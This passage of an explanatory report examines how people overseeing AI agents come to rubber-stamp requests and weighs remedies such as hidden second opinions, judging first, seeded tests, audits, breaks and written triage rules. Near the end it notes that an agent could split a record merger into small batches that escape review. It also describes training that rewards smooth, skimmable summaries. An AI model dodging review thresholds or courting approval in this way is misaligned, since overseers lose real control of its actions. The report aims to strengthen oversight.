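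Hiding the first opinion makes the second one more independent. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1.1 million examinations in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. Seeing a decision not to recall made almost no difference, perhaps because readers already expect most mammograms to be normal.

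It is less clear whether this independence saves lives. The centres found cancer at about the same rate whether or not the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. They sent disagreements to another reader or a group, which may have corrected some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study without this step, in which hiding the first opinion raised the share of cancers found from 76% to 83% but led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. Neither study assigned the method at random.

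Readers also defer to rank. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in a Scottish screening service agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. The study found no link between agreement and cancer detection, but it covered only 11 readers. A junior overseer who sees a senior colleague's approval may likewise hesitate to reject the request.

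Adding a person helps less when that person doesn't have to give a separate verdict. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. A computer announced events that needed a response, but missed six and gave six wrong instructions. Pairs made as many mistakes as people working alone, even though both members were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilot also had arithmetic to do, and only the pilot pressed the buttons. In breast screening, by contrast, each reader has to record a decision about every woman.

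Having a second person review all 240 requests an hour would double a workload that is already impossible. If only 0.8% of the requests were for irreversible actions, as in Anthropic's wider data, and the software could identify them, a second review of those would add about a minute and a half of work an hour. The second reviewer should answer before seeing the first reviewer's answer, and if they disagree, the action should wait until somebody resolves the disagreement.

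### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An overseer can gain some of the same independence alone by forming an opinion first, as the Colorado child welfare teams did.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. Each person looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some had no help. Others immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion with an explanation, and one version also warned them when the AI was unsure. The rest each had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

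Taken together, people in these last three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion immediately. They still followed some, and so made mistakes they would have avoided without any AI. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. The designs that most reduced the following of wrong suggestions were also the ones people liked least, so a company that chooses its review screen by user ratings might pick one of the least effective designs.

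Reminding people to check may not help. Half of Skitka's participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the computer, and it didn't reduce their errors. Training that told them they must verify didn't help either. Training that explained how people over-rely on automation did help. Participants who received it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But it didn't help them notice events that the computer had failed to announce, which are the closest match to an agent that goes wrong without reporting it.

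It is hard to judge a permission prompt before seeing the machine's recommendation, because the request is itself the recommendation. The software could hide the agent's explanation until the overseer has said what they think the command will change. But at 240 requests an hour, spending 30 seconds on each would add two hours of delay for every hour of requests. The method suits plans and finished work better. For example, before opening a report that all 12,000 customer records have moved, the overseer could write down which totals should match. Colleagues can later compare that note with what the overseer approved. The method would fail if a busy overseer typed "looks fine" every time.

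### Having to explain how you decided

Making people answerable for their decisions has had mixed results. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable didn't significantly change how well they performed. But pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people, so this result doesn't show that an employer can create the feeling.

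Other experiments are more encouraging. In a university thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites work from 2000 in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people performed better when they were answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that the effect of accountability depends on what people are answerable for.

Holding people who oversee AI agents accountable only for results would probably give them too little reason to check carefully. Most actions agents take are harmless, so an overseer who reads nothing will usually have a good record. A manager could instead pick a few approvals each week and ask what the overseer looked at before deciding. This suggestion is an inference from the pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation, and nobody has tested it on overseers. Overseers could also start preparing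 respectable explanations instead of checking carefully.

### Rest and rotation

European rules let airport screeners look at X-ray images for at most 20 minutes before they take a break or change tasks. Buser and colleagues tested whether the limit is necessary by having 71 professional screeners work for an hour, either with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes or without stopping. The breaks made no difference to detection, and neither group got worse during the hour at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. But the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

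Screeners did change how readily they raised an alarm. When only one bag in eight contained a threat, they became more inclined to pass bags after the first 20 minutes, whereas when half the bags did, they became more inclined to stop them. They were adjusting to how often they had seen threats, which fits the idea that Anthropic's testers grew used to harmless prompts.

Seeded tests could counter that habit by making bad requests more common. But bad requests would still be rare if only 3% of requests were seeded, so most of the benefit would have to come from the feedback.

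Breaks may matter more when the work is fast. Buser also followed 22 screeners at an airport for four months, who could work for up to an hour at a time. Their catch rate fell over a session only when they were processing many images a minute. They could stop whenever they felt tired, on average after 35 minutes, so people who have to keep working may do worse than these results suggest. An overseer who faces a request every 15 seconds probably needs a strict schedule of breaks, but one with a light queue may not.

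Unlike rest, rotating agents between people could lead someone to question a task that the previous overseer had stopped noticing, because whoever takes over has to find out what each agent is doing. But the newcomer lacks the context to judge the task, so very short rotations could leave every agent with someone who barely understands its work.

### Does overseeing agents wear away the skill it needs?

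Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which they see as a deeper problem than fatigue. As agents take over the work, people get less practice at it and lose track of what is going on. They become worse at recognising mistakes just as the agents take on tasks where mistakes do more harm. The argument extends a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, which used the term "irony of automation" for the way better automation leaves its operator less prepared to step in.

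Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they haven't measured it in a deployed system. Companies may train or evaluate agents using people's approvals. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. This could happen without the agents' developers intending it.

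The cited evidence for lost skill is suggestive but indirect. It comes from studies in which people who used AI did less critical thinking, a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, and accounts of developers who felt distant from the code they had to review. None of this work followed overseers for a year to see whether they caught fewer errors.

People can also check poorly long before their skills have had time to fade. In another experiment in Skitka's report, students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.2 of the same events. All the students had just learned the task, so those with the aid missed more because they relied on it, not because they had forgotten how to do the work. Practice without AI might preserve skill, but it wouldn't necessarily make people check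 for events the AI doesn't report.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages to read, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions during a long task. That difference explains why adaptation might be harder, but not why it would fail. They agree that better tools would help, but not that tools can fix long shifts or an employer's targets. They also doubt that better-aligned agents will soon make oversight unnecessary.

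They expect organisations to pick several remedies from their list and combine them. Most of the evidence in the table comes from other kinds of work.

| Remedy | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Record your own view before seeing the agent's | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted in the meal experiment, but people disliked it |
| Better choice of decisions | Review related actions together, and leave simple checks to software | Simulations favour targeting, but Yan's participants didn't check better with fewer prompts |
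| Monitoring of reviewers | Seeded tests, audits and review times | Airport tests predict who catches smuggled items; the other signs are untested on overseers |
| Training and practice | Regularly do the task without AI | Explaining over-reliance reduced one kind of error; there is no direct test of practice |
| Scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation | No gain in detection from breaks in the airport experiment, but less distress |
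| Design of the role | Separate the overseer from whoever benefits from approval | No direct test, though it would remove a clear conflict of interest |

A developer who runs their own agents can't separate the roles alone, but a colleague could review the few actions that might hurt outsiders.

### Oversight as a job

People may also check badly because nobody has told them what the job is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people who had marked student work to oversee an AI doing the same job. They had 20 minutes to check its marks on 82 answers, about 15 seconds each.

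Most participants began by re-marking every answer themselves, which they found slow and frustrating. In discussion, they came up with other approaches. Some would check answers given full marks or none, where they expected the AI to make mistakes, and others would check students who had only just failed. They also talked about choosing the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is close to creaming, although nobody was counting their successes.

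The participants then designed the screen they wanted. Several groups left out the "accept" button for each answer because it tempted them to mark everything again. They added ways to sort answers by the AI's confidence, and one group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. Faas and colleagues used these ideas and research on job design to draw up 12 points for designers to consider, such as giving overseers a clear role, varied work, feedback on what their corrections achieved, contact with colleagues and a manageable load.

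The study shows what a dozen people wanted, but it didn't test whether their designs would catch more errors. There is reason for caution, because participants in the meal experiment preferred the screens that protected them least. Still, a person who finds the job pointless has little reason to do it carefully. One participant who set out to save students from failing unfairly had a better experience than the rest of the group. An organisation could give overseers a similar purpose by showing them whom their checks protect.

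### Written rules for what to read

Overseers who can't read everything will follow some rule about what to read, whether or not anyone writes it down. A written rule might be to check payments and customer data first, open every agent's work at least once an hour, and check one in 20 of the remaining actions at random. Writing the rule down shows managers that most actions will get no human check, so they can decide whether to accept that risk.

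A written rule can also direct attention to quiet agents, which people tend to leave until last when they triage informally. It makes the choice of what to check depend less on mood, and it protects an overseer who followed it from taking all the blame for a mistake in work they didn't check. Nobody seems to have compared written and informal triage among people who oversee agents, so these advantages are inferences.

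Without any discretion, overseers couldn't act on things they know but the rule's author didn't, such as the homelessness that the Polish questionnaire left out. Suppose a rule exempts any merger of fewer than 100 customer records from review. An overseer who knows the business could notice that two "duplicates" are a father and son with the same name, but wouldn't be asked to look. An agent that split a large merger into batches of fewer than 100 records would also escape review, even if it didn't intend to.

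A sensible compromise is to set a minimum level of checking and leave the overseer some time to follow hunches. If the overseer records what prompted each extra check, and those checks keep finding mistakes, the organisation can change the rule.

The final table lists each measure alongside four of the coping habits. Its entries are inferences because most of the evidence comes from airports, clinics and laboratories.

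| Measure | Rubber-stamping | Creaming | Neglect of quiet agents | Drift towards measured targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded tests | Measure it directly | Expose it if hard cases contain tests too | Help only if some tests are in work that raises no alert | A risk if overseers learn to recognise the tests |
| Random audits | Weak evidence when dangers are rare | Can find errors in the hard cases people avoided | Strong if the sample includes unopened work | Fairly resistant, because nobody can predict the sample |
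| Independent second reader | Helps if the first answer stays hidden | Little effect | None unless someone assigns the quiet work | A risk if managers reward agreement |
| Explaining how you decided | May help if approvals need explaining too | Helps if overseers must explain which cases they chose | Helps if they must also explain what they left out | A risk of paperwork in place of checks |
| Judging first | Helps with plans and finished work | Little effect | None, because no decision comes up | A risk of token answers |
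| Rest and rotation | Rest may help under heavy load | Little effect | A new overseer may open ignored work | Little effect |
| Written triage rules | Don't ensure a careful reading | Limit it by setting the order | Strong if every agent gets a turn | A risk that people open work only to tick a box |
| No targets for requests cleared | Removes one reason to approve quickly | Removes one reason to pick easy cases | Frees time, but doesn't direct it | Removes the worst target, though another may replace it |
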